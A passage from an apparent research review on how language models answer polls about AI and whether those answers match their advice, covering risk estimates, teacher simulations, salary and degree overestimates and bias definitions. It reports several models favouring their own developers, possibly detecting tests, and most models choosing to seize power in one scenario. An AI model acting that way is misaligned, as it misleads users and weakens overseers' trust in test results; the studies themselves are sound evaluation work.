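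The evidence on region is weaker than it looks in the table. Kauk reports in the main text that models from Chinese developers gave higher estimates than those from American developers (P = 0.023). The difference would be about two percentage points at a starting point of 10%. But he sorted developers into three regions (17 American, 13 Chinese and three from elsewhere), and his appendix includes a joint test of whether region made any difference. It gave P = 0.069 for the best estimate, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. For the upper bound it gave P = 0.005, so the models from Chinese developers do seem to allow for worse outcomes. That would be surprising if models repeated the opinions of their home public, because Stanford HAI counts China among the countries most optimistic about AI.

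Kauk had a cleaner comparison for reasoning, because 168 models answered at two or more reasoning levels and he could compare each model with itself. More reasoning barely changed the best estimate but widened the range around it. Compared with medium reasoning, the upper bound was 1.5 points lower without reasoning and 2.7 points higher at the maximum. The lower bound was half a point higher without reasoning. Kauk got similar results when he used the number of tokens a model spent on reasoning instead of the requested setting. Neither the amount of text a model can take in at once nor whether its developer has released its weights had a detectable effect on the estimate.

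### Where the 10% may come from

Kauk's most direct evidence that the models echo human writing is that 18% of their explanations mention surveys, experts or similar sources. He found these by searching for single words, so an explanation would count even if it only mentioned that experts disagree. The search would also miss explanations that repeated a survey figure without mentioning its source.

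The order of the reply weakens this evidence further. Kauk's format put the probability first and the explanation last, so a model that answered without reasoning wrote its number before justifying it. Its explanation may be plausible without being the reason for the number. Models that reasoned first may have drawn on remembered surveys at that stage, but Kauk did not analyse their reasoning.

Most of the models could not have taken the 10% from the latest AI Impacts survey, whose median is also 10%. AI Impacts published those results in September 2026, and half the models in the sample were already available by early March. They could have picked up the figure elsewhere, for instance from the 2023 survey, in which the median was 5% or 10% depending on the version of the question. Ten per cent is also a convenient round number for "unlikely, but not negligible", and the models may have learned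 from people to use it that way.

The prompt could have raised the estimates. Kauk kept the wording of the survey question but added descriptions of all four causes, which mention engineered pathogens, automated warfare, and AI systems that seek power or pretend to be under control. A person who had just read these descriptions might well give a higher probability than one who had read only the question. The effect on models is unknown because every call included the descriptions. Kauk ran a pilot with an earlier version of the prompt but did not analyse it.

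Kauk used one prompt in one language, which he names as a limitation. The averages of five runs had reliabilities of 0.85 for the estimate, 0.86 for the lower bound and 0.90 for the upper bound. But repeating the same prompt can't show the effect of paraphrasing it, which reversed some models' answers in Röttger and colleagues' political test. Moving the list of causes to a separate conversation and testing a few alternative wordings would cost only a few dollars per version at Kauk's prices.

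At default settings, 88% of the models' answers on the most likely cause were rogue AI, 10% were an AI race, 1% were organisational failures, and almost none were malicious use. Kauk shuffled the list for every call, so a preference for the first or last option can't explain the result. However, the answer varied between runs in 28% of the combinations of model and setting.

The AI researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues most often named malicious use as their main worry about AI in general, and only 4% named alignment and control. These answers don't conflict with those of Kauk's models, though they seem very different, because the models' answers were about what would cause the worst possible outcome.

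Because the models are not independent, the tight range around 10% reflects which models OpenRouter offered in November 2026 and adds little to what researchers know about the risk. Kauk discloses that he used Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, to help with the coding, analysis and writing, and says he checked all of its output. His code and the raw replies are public, so others can repeat the analysis.

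### Models in the role of teachers

Tao and colleagues used a much larger human survey, the Teaching and Learning International Survey (TALIS). It is run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and samples schools and then teachers within them. The 2024 edition put ten statements about AI in education to 278,383 teachers in 55 countries and territories. Five describe benefits, such as helping teachers improve lesson plans or automate administrative tasks, and five describe risks, such as letting students pass off others' work as their own or endangering the privacy of their data.

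Teachers answered on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (4), or chose "I don't know", which the researchers treated as missing data. They averaged each teacher's answers into one score for benefits and one for risks, then used the survey's weights to calculate national averages. Teachers in Vietnam, Uzbekistan, Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan saw large benefits and small risks. Those in France and most Nordic countries saw smaller benefits and greater risks. Teachers in the United States, Australia and New Zealand scored fairly high on both, a pattern that a single combined score would not have shown.

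The researchers tested Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast, each at two settings, high reasoning and little or no reasoning, for a total of eight configurations. In the first condition, the prompt told the model that it was a primary or secondary school teacher answering a survey about AI in education. In the second, the prompt also named the teacher's country. Each configuration took the survey ten times per condition, and its answers varied very little. When the prompt named no country, six of the eight configurations gave the same answer in all ten runs to at least seven of the ten statements.

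All the models overstated the benefits teachers see in AI. When the prompt named no country, their benefit scores were near or above the highest national average. Most models also overstated the risks teachers see, and GPT-5.2 rated them above the average of every country in the survey. Grok 4 Fast without reasoning came closest to the teachers' overall view of the risks. As a group, the models portrayed a teacher who sees both great benefits and great risks, a combination not typical of any of the 55 countries.

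### What naming the country changed

If a model knew how teachers' views differ around the world, naming the country should have brought its answers closer to the national averages. On benefits, this helped Gemini 3 Flash somewhat, reducing its average error from 0.82 to 0.70 points with no reasoning and from 0.56 to 0.50 with high reasoning. The other models' errors mostly changed little, though Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 0.33 to 0.38 with high reasoning. On risks, the error fell significantly only for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, by 0.02 points, and rose significantly for three other configurations.

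The table gives each configuration's results with the country named. The error is the average distance from the national scores, in points on the four-point scale. The correlation measures how well the model ordered the countries, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Model and reasoning | Benefits: error | Benefits: correlation | Risks: error | Risks: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
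| Gemini 3 Flash, high | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, none | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2, none | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, high | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, low | 0.38 | −0.13 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Grok 4 Fast, high | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| Grok 4 Fast, none | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

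A model that does well on one measure often does poorly on the other. On benefits, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning had the largest error and the best correlation. It ranked the countries well but scored nearly all of them too high. On risks, Claude Haiku 4.5 with low reasoning had a small error and a correlation of practically zero. A model can get this result by giving almost the same score for every country, if that score is near the middle and the countries do not differ much. The small error is therefore not evidence that the model had any information about teachers in particular countries.

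Correlations of about 0.3 are weak evidence here. With 55 countries, a correlation of about 0.27 passes the usual test of significance. The table contains 16 correlations, so about one would pass by chance even if the models' answers were unrelated to the teachers'. The results for Gemini on benefits are far too strong to be due to chance. Tao and colleagues conclude that some models may help researchers think of hypotheses about differences between countries, but that none should replace surveys of teachers.

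More reasoning did not reliably bring the models' answers closer to the teachers'. On questions about benefits, it moved Gemini closer and Grok further away. On questions about risks, it increased Gemini's error from 0.11 to 0.29 and Grok's from 0.11 to 0.30. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.2 and Claude. The Grok result is harder to interpret than the others because the researchers could not switch reasoning on and off within one model, so they compared two versions.

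### Why the models' teachers agreed with so much

Tao and colleagues suggest that the models learned from public discussion of AI, which may exaggerate both the hopes and the fears, and from feedback by people who mostly weren't teachers. Teachers also draw on their classroom experience when they answer. This explanation is reasonable, but their experiment can't distinguish it from a simpler one.

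All ten statements assert that AI does something, so a model that tended to agree with any statement would score high on both benefits and risks, which is the pattern the researchers found. A model that answered "agree" (3) to everything would score 3.0 on both scales, half a point above the midpoint, without distinguishing between good and bad effects of AI. Some teachers may also agree too readily, so this tendency would create a gap between models and teachers only if it were stronger in the models. Reversed statements would show how much of the pattern comes from the models' tendency to agree, although TALIS has no teacher responses to reversed statements for comparison.

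Some of the statements are also hard to deny. One is that AI makes recommendations that may not be appropriate or correct. A model can draw on plenty of text about such errors, while a teacher who has rarely used AI might disagree or choose "I don't know". The researchers' baseline covers only teachers who took a position, not those who chose "I don't know".

The models are also newer than the TALIS answers, which were collected in the 2023–24 cycle. Teachers may have come to see more benefits and more risks since then, in which case a model that correctly described teachers in 2026 would look wrong. The models also received everything in English, although teachers answered in their own languages. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch may have made the countries look more alike in the models' answers.

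They did test one change of wording, describing the teacher more narrowly as someone who taught grades 6 to 9. This moved most scores by less than 0.05 points and only one configuration's by as much as 0.2. The vague phrase "primary or secondary" is therefore unlikely to have caused the errors on benefits, most of which were around 0.4 points or more. The test doesn't show how the models would have responded to differently worded statements.

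Whatever their cause, these gaps show that the models simulate teachers inaccurately. GPT-5.2, for example, plays a teacher who is more worried than the average teacher in any country. It might answer quite differently if a user asked, without assigning it a role, whether AI is bad for schools. Measuring that default answer would require a prompt with no teacher role, and the answer could then be compared with the views of parents or students as well as teachers. Tao and colleagues worry that models could mislead teachers who ask them for advice on using AI, but their experiment did not test such advice.

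### Regulation, jobs and the moral status of AI

Few other studies have compared models' and people's answers to questions about AI. Researchers have extensively polled people about AI regulation, jobs and the rights of AI systems, and models about politics and values.

Few such studies exist, even though human baselines are available. Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49% of its American respondents in 2023 thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow, and 19% were uncertain. It also cites a poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute in which 72% preferred to slow AI development down and 8% preferred to speed it up. The two questions differ, so a study would have to copy one of them exactly, including its answer options.

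The moral status of AI is harder to poll because most of the questions are hypothetical. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and members of the public how an AI system should be treated if they were confident it had subjective experience. Of 231 AI researchers, 29% agreed that such a system should be able to express some civil and political rights, and 49% disagreed. Opinion on "computing rights" was more evenly divided, with 35% in favour and 40% against.

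A researcher who put these items to a model would have to keep the assumption in the prompt and check that the model accepted it. A model might reject the right on the grounds that current AI systems have no subjective experience. That would answer a different question from the one the surveyed researchers answered, but a program that recorded only "disagree" would count the two answers as the same.

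### Informal polls

Some websites ask models about AI rights, but as demonstrations. On one by CivAI, an American non-profit organisation, visitors can answer questions such as whether artificial intelligences should have rights and compare their answers with the models'. The site doesn't use a survey of the public, so each visitor's answer is the only human baseline.

CivAI concludes from the effect of assigned roles that AI systems lack stable values, but this doesn't follow. A model playing a judge and then a religious leader should give different answers if those people would. To show instability, a model's answers would have to change under the same instructions, or under wordings with the same meaning.

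The demonstration is still useful for finding cases to test. In The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions*, a reporter describes running the demonstration's questions ten times. Asked to choose a favourite person from Mahatma Gandhi and four technology executives, nearly every model picked Gandhi. Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1 always picked Elon Musk, who runs their developer, xAI, but the older Grok 3 chose Gandhi. Grok 4.1 Fast gave Musk's role in creating it as a reason. The question isn't about AI policy, but the answers show that a model can openly favour its developer, and that models from the same company can differ in whether they do.

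The Decoder also found a case in which the recorded option misrepresents the model's answer. In a scenario about a corrupt government that peaceful protest had failed to remove, most models chose to overthrow it and seize power. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose to do nothing, explaining that it could not endorse violence and objected to having so few options. A table of results would leave out this explanation and make the model look passive.

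The wording of the question is an even bigger problem in Opper's *should humans ALWAYS be granted inherently more rights than robots or AIs?*, an online poll in which six models each voted once. All six voted "no", but this doesn't show unanimous support for AI rights, because the word "always" makes "yes" very hard to defend. A person who thinks that no existing AI deserves any rights could still vote "no" because a conscious machine might exist one day. Sonar Pro, one of the six, argued similarly that an absolute rule overlooks AI systems that might become sentient. A single vote also can't establish a model's usual answer.

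## Whether poll answers match what models tell users

People ask chatbots to recommend a degree, summarise an article or estimate a salary before an interview, but few ask them to finish Pew's sentence about excitement and concern. A model's poll answers matter to these users only if they predict what it says in response to practical requests. Psychologists call this *criterion validity*, the extent to which questionnaire scores correlate with something outside the questionnaire.

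Models' poll answers may not match what they tell users. Röttger and colleagues found that some forced choices reversed when models wrote freely. Even a consistent model could seem to contradict itself, because poll questions often differ from users' questions. A careers adviser who fears AI might still tell a student to study it because the pay is good. Advice to study AI is therefore weak evidence that a model would choose "more excited than concerned" in a poll.

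### Recommendations, salaries and degrees

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tests whether models favor AI in ordinary advice and estimates, rather than in poll answers. The first version, from January, covered 17 models. The revised version covers 11 newer ones: GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3 and seven models whose weights anyone can download. Only some of its four parts have a true value to check the answers against.

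| Test | Cases | Result | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked advice | 100 questions | AI appears in 75% of lists | None |
| Salary estimates | 2,004 job records | Average error 7.5 points higher for AI jobs | Recorded wage |
| Changed job title | 495 matched pairs of jobs | Estimate 10.2% higher with the AI title | None for a job under its new title |
| Degrees awarded | 608 yearly programme records | Estimates 28% higher for AI, relative to the true counts | Recorded number |

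The advice questions, 25 each on investments, study, careers and startups, did not mention AI. A typical one was "What are the top 5 fields to study right now?" The model had to return five ranked recommendations without explanations. AI appeared in 99% of the lists on study and on startups, 61% of those on careers and 41% of those on investments, and it was usually ranked first when it appeared.

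Nobody can say how often AI *should* appear in such lists, and Trabelsi and colleagues claim only that it is prominent. The wording of the questions probably contributed to that prominence. Every question asked for the "top", "best" or "most promising" options at present, and the researchers cite other work in which such phrases made models recommend AI more often. They also counted recommendations by keyword, so an AI-powered bookkeeping tool would count as much as a career in AI research.

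The salary test has a firmer basis because it uses U.S. government records of employers' applications for H-1B visas, which let them hire skilled foreign workers. The researchers matched 1,002 jobs with AI-related titles to 1,002 other jobs on year, occupation, state, industry and wage level. The models estimated each job's pay from its title, occupation, location and industry, without being told the employer. On average, they overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. The difference was positive for every model, ranging from 4.6 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

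One of the tested models had also sorted the job titles into AI and non-AI. A human expert who didn't see its labels agreed with 190 of the 200 checked, and leaving that model out of the salary test barely changed the result. The recorded wage is a bigger concern because the appendix calls it the "prevailing wage", which in these applications normally means the going rate for an occupation in an area. That rate would miss any extra pay for AI skills within the occupation, so part of the apparent overestimate could reflect real pay. But the appendix also refers to wages reported by employers, so it's unclear which figure the researchers used.

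This doubt doesn't affect the size of the change in the next test. The researchers took 495 pairs of one AI job and one other job, and asked for a pay estimate for each job under both titles, changing nothing else in the prompt. The AI title raised the estimate by 10.2%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 11%. They report that the estimate under the AI title was 7.3% higher than the recorded difference in pay would justify, which implies a recorded difference of about 2.7% (1.102/1.073 ≈ 1.027). The test shows that the title causes the increase, but not which word in the title does. Going from "Software Developer" to "Senior Machine Learning Engineer", for example, would change the seniority as well as the subject.

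In the last test, the models estimated how many degrees or other credentials a college programme awarded in a given year. The researchers compared 304 records of AI programmes with 304 records of related computing programmes, such as computer science and information security. They matched the records on year, type of credential, region, the size and control of the institution, and the previous year's awards, which the models were also told. To allow for programmes that awarded nothing, they measured error as (prediction + 1)/(true number + 1). This ratio was 28% higher for AI programmes, with an interval of 13% to 46%.

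That percentage can make small mistakes look large. A third of the programmes awarded no credentials, and predicting one credential for such a programme gives a ratio of 2, or 100% too high. Many AI programmes are also new, and among programmes with a record from the year before, the excess fell to 15%, with an interval that barely excluded zero. The direction of the result seems fairly secure, but the size of the excess seems uncertain.

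Trabelsi and colleagues call all of this "pro-AI bias". The phrase describes a systematic error in the answers about salaries and degrees, which can be checked against recorded figures, but it can only describe a pattern in the recommendations, which have no such figures to check against.

The first version reported that commercial models leaned toward AI more than open ones, with AI in 88% and 75% of their lists respectively. That gap shrank in the revised version, where the averages are about 78% and 74%, and changing the title had slightly more effect on the open models. The first version also examined how 12 open models represent phrases internally. "Artificial Intelligence" was closer than other fields to phrases such as "the leading academic discipline", but also to "the most disappointing academic discipline". This suggests the term is prominent in these models, but gives little evidence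 about whether they favour it.

An older, informal test found no clear lean. The experimenter added publications on AI policy to résumés and had GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 score them. Rewriting the titles to favour AI, for instance by replacing "AI misuse" with "AI overregulation", made no clear difference to the scores, and neither did a statement at the top that the applicant was for or against AI. Newer models may behave differently. The result also doesn't rule out that models overestimate AI salaries, since a model could do that without rewarding people who like AI.

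### How models discuss their own developers

A model might also protect the company that made it, and questions about AI in general would not reveal this. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested 21 models, three from each of seven companies, on 206 negative news stories about those companies. Most of the stories came from the New York Times and links on Hacker News, a technology forum. The researchers combined the stories with 25 requests a user might make, such as to summarise the story, judge whether its author was fair, or say whether it was a reason to boycott the company. Other language models graded each reply from 1 to 5 for how favourably it treated the company, without being told which model had written it.

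The raw grades can't show loyalty, because some companies' scandals are milder than others' and some models are kinder about everyone. The analysis removes both differences, as an example with made-up grades shows:

| Who wrote the replies | Stories about Company A | Stories about other companies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's models | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Other companies' models | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 |

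Other companies' models also give higher grades on stories about A, so those stories are probably milder. A's own models favor them by 0.2 points more, and that extra amount is their partiality. The calculation uses no survey of the public. People might judge a story more harshly than any model does, but their judgment would be the same whichever model discussed it, so it cancels out when one difference is subtracted from the other.

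Finke and Casper report partiality on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that a model completely favours its own company and completely disfavours the rest. The estimates were 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic, 0.036 for OpenAI, and close to zero for Alibaba, Meta and Google. On the five-point grading scale, xAI's estimate equals roughly 0.6 points and OpenAI's about 0.14, which a user could hardly notice in a single conversation.

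The researchers registered their method in advance and found no sign that the grading models favoured their own companies. Correcting for stories that broke after a model's training ended barely changed the results. Models sometimes suspected a story was fake, which complicates the findings. A keyword search found such doubts in 22% of replies about Anthropic from its own Claude models, and in 9% of those models' replies about other companies. Claude models were also the only ones that sometimes warned users about their connection to the company under discussion.

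At all four companies with a clear effect, the newest and most capable model was the least biased toward its developer. Developers may have reduced the problem, or these models may be better at recognising when they are being tested. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, or whether any company intended the effect. It also doesn't measure attitudes toward AI in general, since a model could be frank about its developer's scandals and still recommend AI to every student who asks for advice.

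### One test may not predict another

Trabelsi and colleagues didn't poll their models, so their study can't show whether the models with the largest salary effects would also sound the most optimistic about AI in a poll. But in their published figures, the models that lean furthest toward AI in one task mostly don't do so in the others. Gemma-4-31B recommended AI most often, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the largest salary effect, and Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest effect on degrees.

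Ranking all 11 models on each task gives a correlation of 0.20 between the salary and degree effects. Recommendations have a correlation of −0.16 with the salary effect and −0.26 with the degree effect. With so few models, all three correlations are compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one. Still, they don't support the idea of a single "pro-AI" trait that a poll could measure. If the three tasks are unrelated, no single poll score could predict them all well.

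Models can rate human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms and still bet on the algorithm more often on some tasks. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) asked eight models from mid-2024 to rate, from 1 to 100, their trust in an algorithm and a human expert at 27 tasks. Every model rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. The study then showed the models ten past predictions from each and asked them to bet on the human or the algorithm. The human was more accurate in half the trials, so always picking the better predictor would have meant choosing the algorithm half the time. On two of the six betting tasks, the models chose the algorithm about 70% of the time.

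The two parts differed in the type of answer and in the information provided, since only the bets came with a track record. The pattern also didn't last. When Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment in January 2026 with six newer models, the average trust gap was close to zero and the models mostly bet on the better predictor. The remaining mismatch was slight and in the opposite direction. Researchers would therefore need to recheck any link between poll answers and behaviour for each generation of models.

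*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found a very close link between models' preferences and their advice on a subject other than AI. Five models chose repeatedly between pairs drawn from 72 entities, and were separately asked which of the two a user should donate to. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. But the two questions are nearly the same, and the second described the decision as subjective, which may have invited the models to use their own preferences. The preferences predicted less on tasks that were less like the original choices. On a reading test where correct answers would earn money for one of the entities, only two of the five models did slightly better for those they preferred. Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer, more complex tasks.

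### A study that would link the two

The missing study would give the same models poll items about AI and user requests on the same subjects, in separate conversations. Each request should be as close to its item as a realistic conversation allows. These are possible pairs:

| Poll item | Matched request | What to score |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI lead to more or fewer jobs? | A translator asks whether to retrain | Whether the reply expects the work to grow or shrink |
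| Will regulation of AI go too far or not far enough? | Summarise an article that gives both sides equal space | How much of the summary goes to each side |
| Does more AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | A daughter asks about AI monitoring in her mother's care home | The balance of benefits and dangers |

People who don't know the model or its poll answers should score the replies. The study should also include requests for figures that official statistics will later report, so that at least some replies can be checked against the true value. Similar requests about another technology, such as gene editing, would serve as a control. This is needed because chatbots tend to encourage their users, and a model whose replies are positive about everything has no particular lean toward AI.

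The researchers would have to decide in advance whether models may give neutral answers. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the choices they made in specific dilemmas. For one Llama model, the correlation was about 0.2 when it had to pick a side in both parts, and about 0.7 when it could answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract part. When models could also give these answers in the dilemmas, many correlations fell to around zero or below, because few clear choices remained.

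The main result would be the correlation between models' poll scores and reply scores, which takes many models to estimate precisely. If 20 models gave a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.77, and similarities between models from the same developer would widen it further. A second analysis could follow Slama and colleagues and test within each model whether the topics on which it is most optimistic in the poll are also those on which it gives the most optimistic advice. With 60 topics, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.5 would be 0.28 to 0.67.

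Random variation between runs also lowers the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of poll scores × reliability of reply scores)

Kauk's averages of five runs had a reliability of 0.85. If the reply scores reached only 0.6, a true correlation of 0.7 between the two would appear as 0.5. The researchers should therefore repeat both measurements and publish the reliability of each.

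Researchers should also report the average difference between poll answers and what models tell users, since a correlation doesn't reflect a shift shared by every model. A poll could rank the models correctly by optimism and still understate how optimistic all of them are with users.

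## Why a gap from the public need not mean bias

A poll can show that a model's answers about AI differ from the public's, but not which answers the model should have given. Suppose a researcher uses balanced wordings and hundreds of runs, gets almost no refusals, and finds that a model gives optimistic answers about AI 30 percentage points more often than the American public does. A newspaper that called the model biased in favour of AI would need a reason, beyond this gap, to think the model should have answered less optimistically.

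### What "bias" can mean

Researchers who study language models have no agreed definition of bias. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, thinks it is fair to ask anyone who calls a model biased what they are claiming. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, treat bias as deviation from a standard, such as an estimate's deviation from the true value or a judgement's deviation from a moral norm. Two people can therefore agree on every number in a study and still disagree about whether the model is biased, because they have different standards in mind.

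Three standards matter most for attitudes toward AI:

| Sense of "bias" | Standard | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure from a population | The answers of a named group at a stated date | A model is less concerned about AI than U.S. adults were in June 2026 | A survey and a set of model answers |
| Systematic error | The truth | A model usually overestimates what AI jobs pay | Recorded values |
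| Undue favour | Fair treatment of everyone concerned | A model excuses its developer for conduct it criticises in other companies | A comparison of how it treats each company |

Calling a gap between a model and a population "bias" implies a fault without adding any information. Error and undue favour can also occur separately. If a model overestimates the number of AI degrees, its mistake may not help any particular company. A model that mentions only flattering facts about its developer favours that company without saying anything false.

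Stinson (2022) argues in *Conceptual Issues in Algorithmic Bias* that statistical bias can also lead to bias that matters morally. For instance, if a model overstated AI salaries and students chose their degrees based on those figures, the numerical error would harm the students and give AI companies more applicants to choose from.

### The missing premise

The newspaper's reasoning has this form:

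1. On this item, the model's answers differ from the public's.
2. On this item, the public's answers are the right standard for the model's answers.
3. Therefore, the model's answers are biased.

The survey supports the first statement but not the second, and the conclusion requires both. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that studies often find that models' political opinions don't match the distribution of human opinion, but that these studies don't argue that the human distribution is neutral.

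Even if the public's answers are the right standard, a gap from them shows only that the model falls short of that standard. To show that the model unduly favours the AI industry, a critic would also need evidence that its answers serve the industry's interests. Whether the public's answers are the right standard depends on the survey question.

The premise that a gap from the public means bias is weakest for forecasts. In Pew's 2024 surveys, reported by McClain and colleagues, 62% of experts but only 33% of the public expected AI to reduce truck drivers' jobs within 20 years. A likely reason is that 51% of experts but only 19% of the public thought today's AI would drive people around better than professional drivers do. Part of the gap reflects uncertainty, because 21% of the public weren't sure. Among members of the public who gave an opinion, about 42% (33/79) expected fewer jobs, which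 is still at least 20 points below the experts' figure.

If AI has reduced the number of truck drivers by 2044, a model that matched the public in 2024 will have been wrong in most of its answers, and a model that always gave the correct forecast will have been 67 points away from the public. The public may still be right, since the law could require a person in the cab of self-driving trucks, so the gap doesn't yet show who is wrong.

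The size and direction of the gap would also vary by occupation. Among both experts and the public, 73% expected fewer jobs for cashiers. Experts were more pessimistic than the public about lawyers (38% versus 23%) and less pessimistic about teachers (31% versus 43%). Judged against the public, a model that repeated the experts' forecasts would look unbiased about cashiers, alarmist about truck drivers and lawyers, and complacent about teachers.

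Pew's question about excitement and concern asks people about their own daily lives. A model has no daily life, so there is no reason its answers should follow the same distribution as the public's. A critic might still worry that a cheerful answer will make users complacent, but that objection is to the answer's effect and would apply even if most of the public were cheerful too.

The public's views carry more weight on policy, which the public has the right to decide. In 2024, 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans were more worried that AI regulation would not go far enough than that it would go too far. A model that regularly told users that regulation was going too far would contradict the majority view in both parties. But the public's right to decide policy doesn't oblige every source of information to agree with it. A newspaper columnist who opposes a popular law isn't biased just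 because most readers support it. To call a gap on policy questions bias, a critic would have to argue that a chatbot should speak for the public, and many people would prefer that it give no opinion.

### A disputed defence of political gaps

Some researchers think developers should accept certain gaps. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that training a model to be honest and harmless necessarily makes it lean left. He considers "bias" the wrong word for this because it suggests a departure from an ideal of neutrality that he thinks is neither possible nor desirable.

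His argument about honesty is more convincing. An honest model will follow the scientific evidence on climate change and vaccines even when many people on one side of politics reject it, so its answers could differ from the public's because the public is wrong.

Hagendorff's argument about harmlessness is weaker. He says that developers train models to avoid harm and treat people fairly, values that liberals emphasise, but not to respect loyalty, authority or tradition. The developers chose this, and a conservative could reasonably call it undue favour. He also cites research linking left-leaning governments with less inequality and better public health, but conservatives may give those outcomes less weight or dispute what caused them.

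Some evidence also counts against the claim that a left-wing lean is inevitable. When Stray and colleagues asked people to rate the default answers of five models, four received more approval from liberals on average, but Grok did not. Hagendorff could reply that Grok's developer had trained it less well for honesty and harmlessness, but he would need evidence for this other than Grok's politics. His argument is also about left and right, so it doesn't show whether honesty would make a model more or less optimistic about AI.

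### Why the model may still be biased

A model may be biased even if its developer can show that it agrees with AI experts. Most of the experts Pew surveyed expected to benefit from AI personally, and people who expected it to do harm may have chosen other careers. O'Donovan and colleagues recommend being sceptical when people assess a technology they have a political or financial stake in. They also reject the common assumption that the public distrusts new technology out of ignorance.

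Working for a private company can't explain all of the experts' optimism, since 55% of those at universities also expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 63% of those at private companies. But academics may owe their grants and careers to AI too. And because experts wrote some of the text that models learn from, a model's agreement with them isn't independent confirmation that they are right.

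The absence of a gap does not show that a model is unbiased either, because opposite errors can cancel out. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Joel P. (2026) asked nine models to vote on 48 Swiss federal referenda. Two of them voted "no" on 83% to 94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. A score that measured only left-right leaning would have missed their strong tendency to vote against change. Similarly, a model might overestimate both the number of software jobs that AI will create and the number of transport jobs it will eliminate. If the two errors were the same size, its forecast for total employment would still be correct.

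A model can also match the public because both make the same mistake. Applying even an accurate generalisation to an individual can be unfair. In Resnik's example, nurses are more likely than not to wear a dress to a formal occasion. It would be inappropriate to assume that a woman in a dress at a party is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit, even if the statistics supported the guess.

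Finally, even a defensible answer that contains no error and favours nobody can cause a problem if a model gives it to millions of people. A columnist who thinks AI will do more good than harm adds one voice to the debate, but a popular chatbot that says so to every user could reduce the range of opinions people encounter.

Switching to another chatbot may not help, because different models sometimes give similar answers. *MillStone* (2025) tested nine models on disputed issues. On 26 issues (24.3%), the models' results were all within ten percentage points of one another, and on 21 of those, nearly all the answers supported the same side. The models disagreed more on other issues. For example, seven overwhelmingly supported withdrawing the U.S. penny from circulation, but in every trial Llama 3.1 8B supported keeping it.

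Azzopardi and Moshfeghi found that most of the models they tested seemed unable to express the views of the authoritarian left or the liberal right, and they worry that such models could narrow public debate. Stray and colleagues cite experiments in which conversations with a model changed people's political attitudes, in one case without intent to persuade. These findings make it plausible that models could narrow public opinion, but they don't show that this has happened.

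### Whether models should mirror the public

A developer could remove a gap by training its model to match the public's answers, but Santurkar and colleagues warn that "exactly matching the opinions of the US population may not be desirable either". A model that reproduced human opinion could reproduce human prejudice, and no single set of answers can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. Santurkar and colleagues recommend using their OpinionQA score to find groups whose views a model misrepresents, rather than as a target to maximise.

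Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that developers should often try to improve on such measures as well as use them for diagnosis. They describe three ways for a model to reflect disagreement, only one of which involves mirroring a population. Each would lead to a different reply if a user asked whether the government should restrict AI development.

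Under *distributional pluralism*, the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 60% of that population favoured restrictions, the model would give that answer about 60% of the time. This is useful for simulating a population or testing a draft survey, but less useful for a chatbot, because the answer each user got would depend on chance. Sorensen and colleagues also point out that a common but harmful opinion would appear often, and that it isn't clear which population a general system such as ChatGPT should match.

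As in earlier studies, post-training made most of the tested models worse at mirroring Americans' answers. For Gemma 7B, the Jensen-Shannon distance from those answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52 after post-training. This is a defect if the developer wants to simulate Americans, but not necessarily if it wants a useful assistant.

Under *Overton pluralism*, the model presents the full range of reasonable answers, so the user can compare the main arguments for and against restrictions. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable. The main danger is false balance, giving a poorly supported claim the same weight as a well-supported one.

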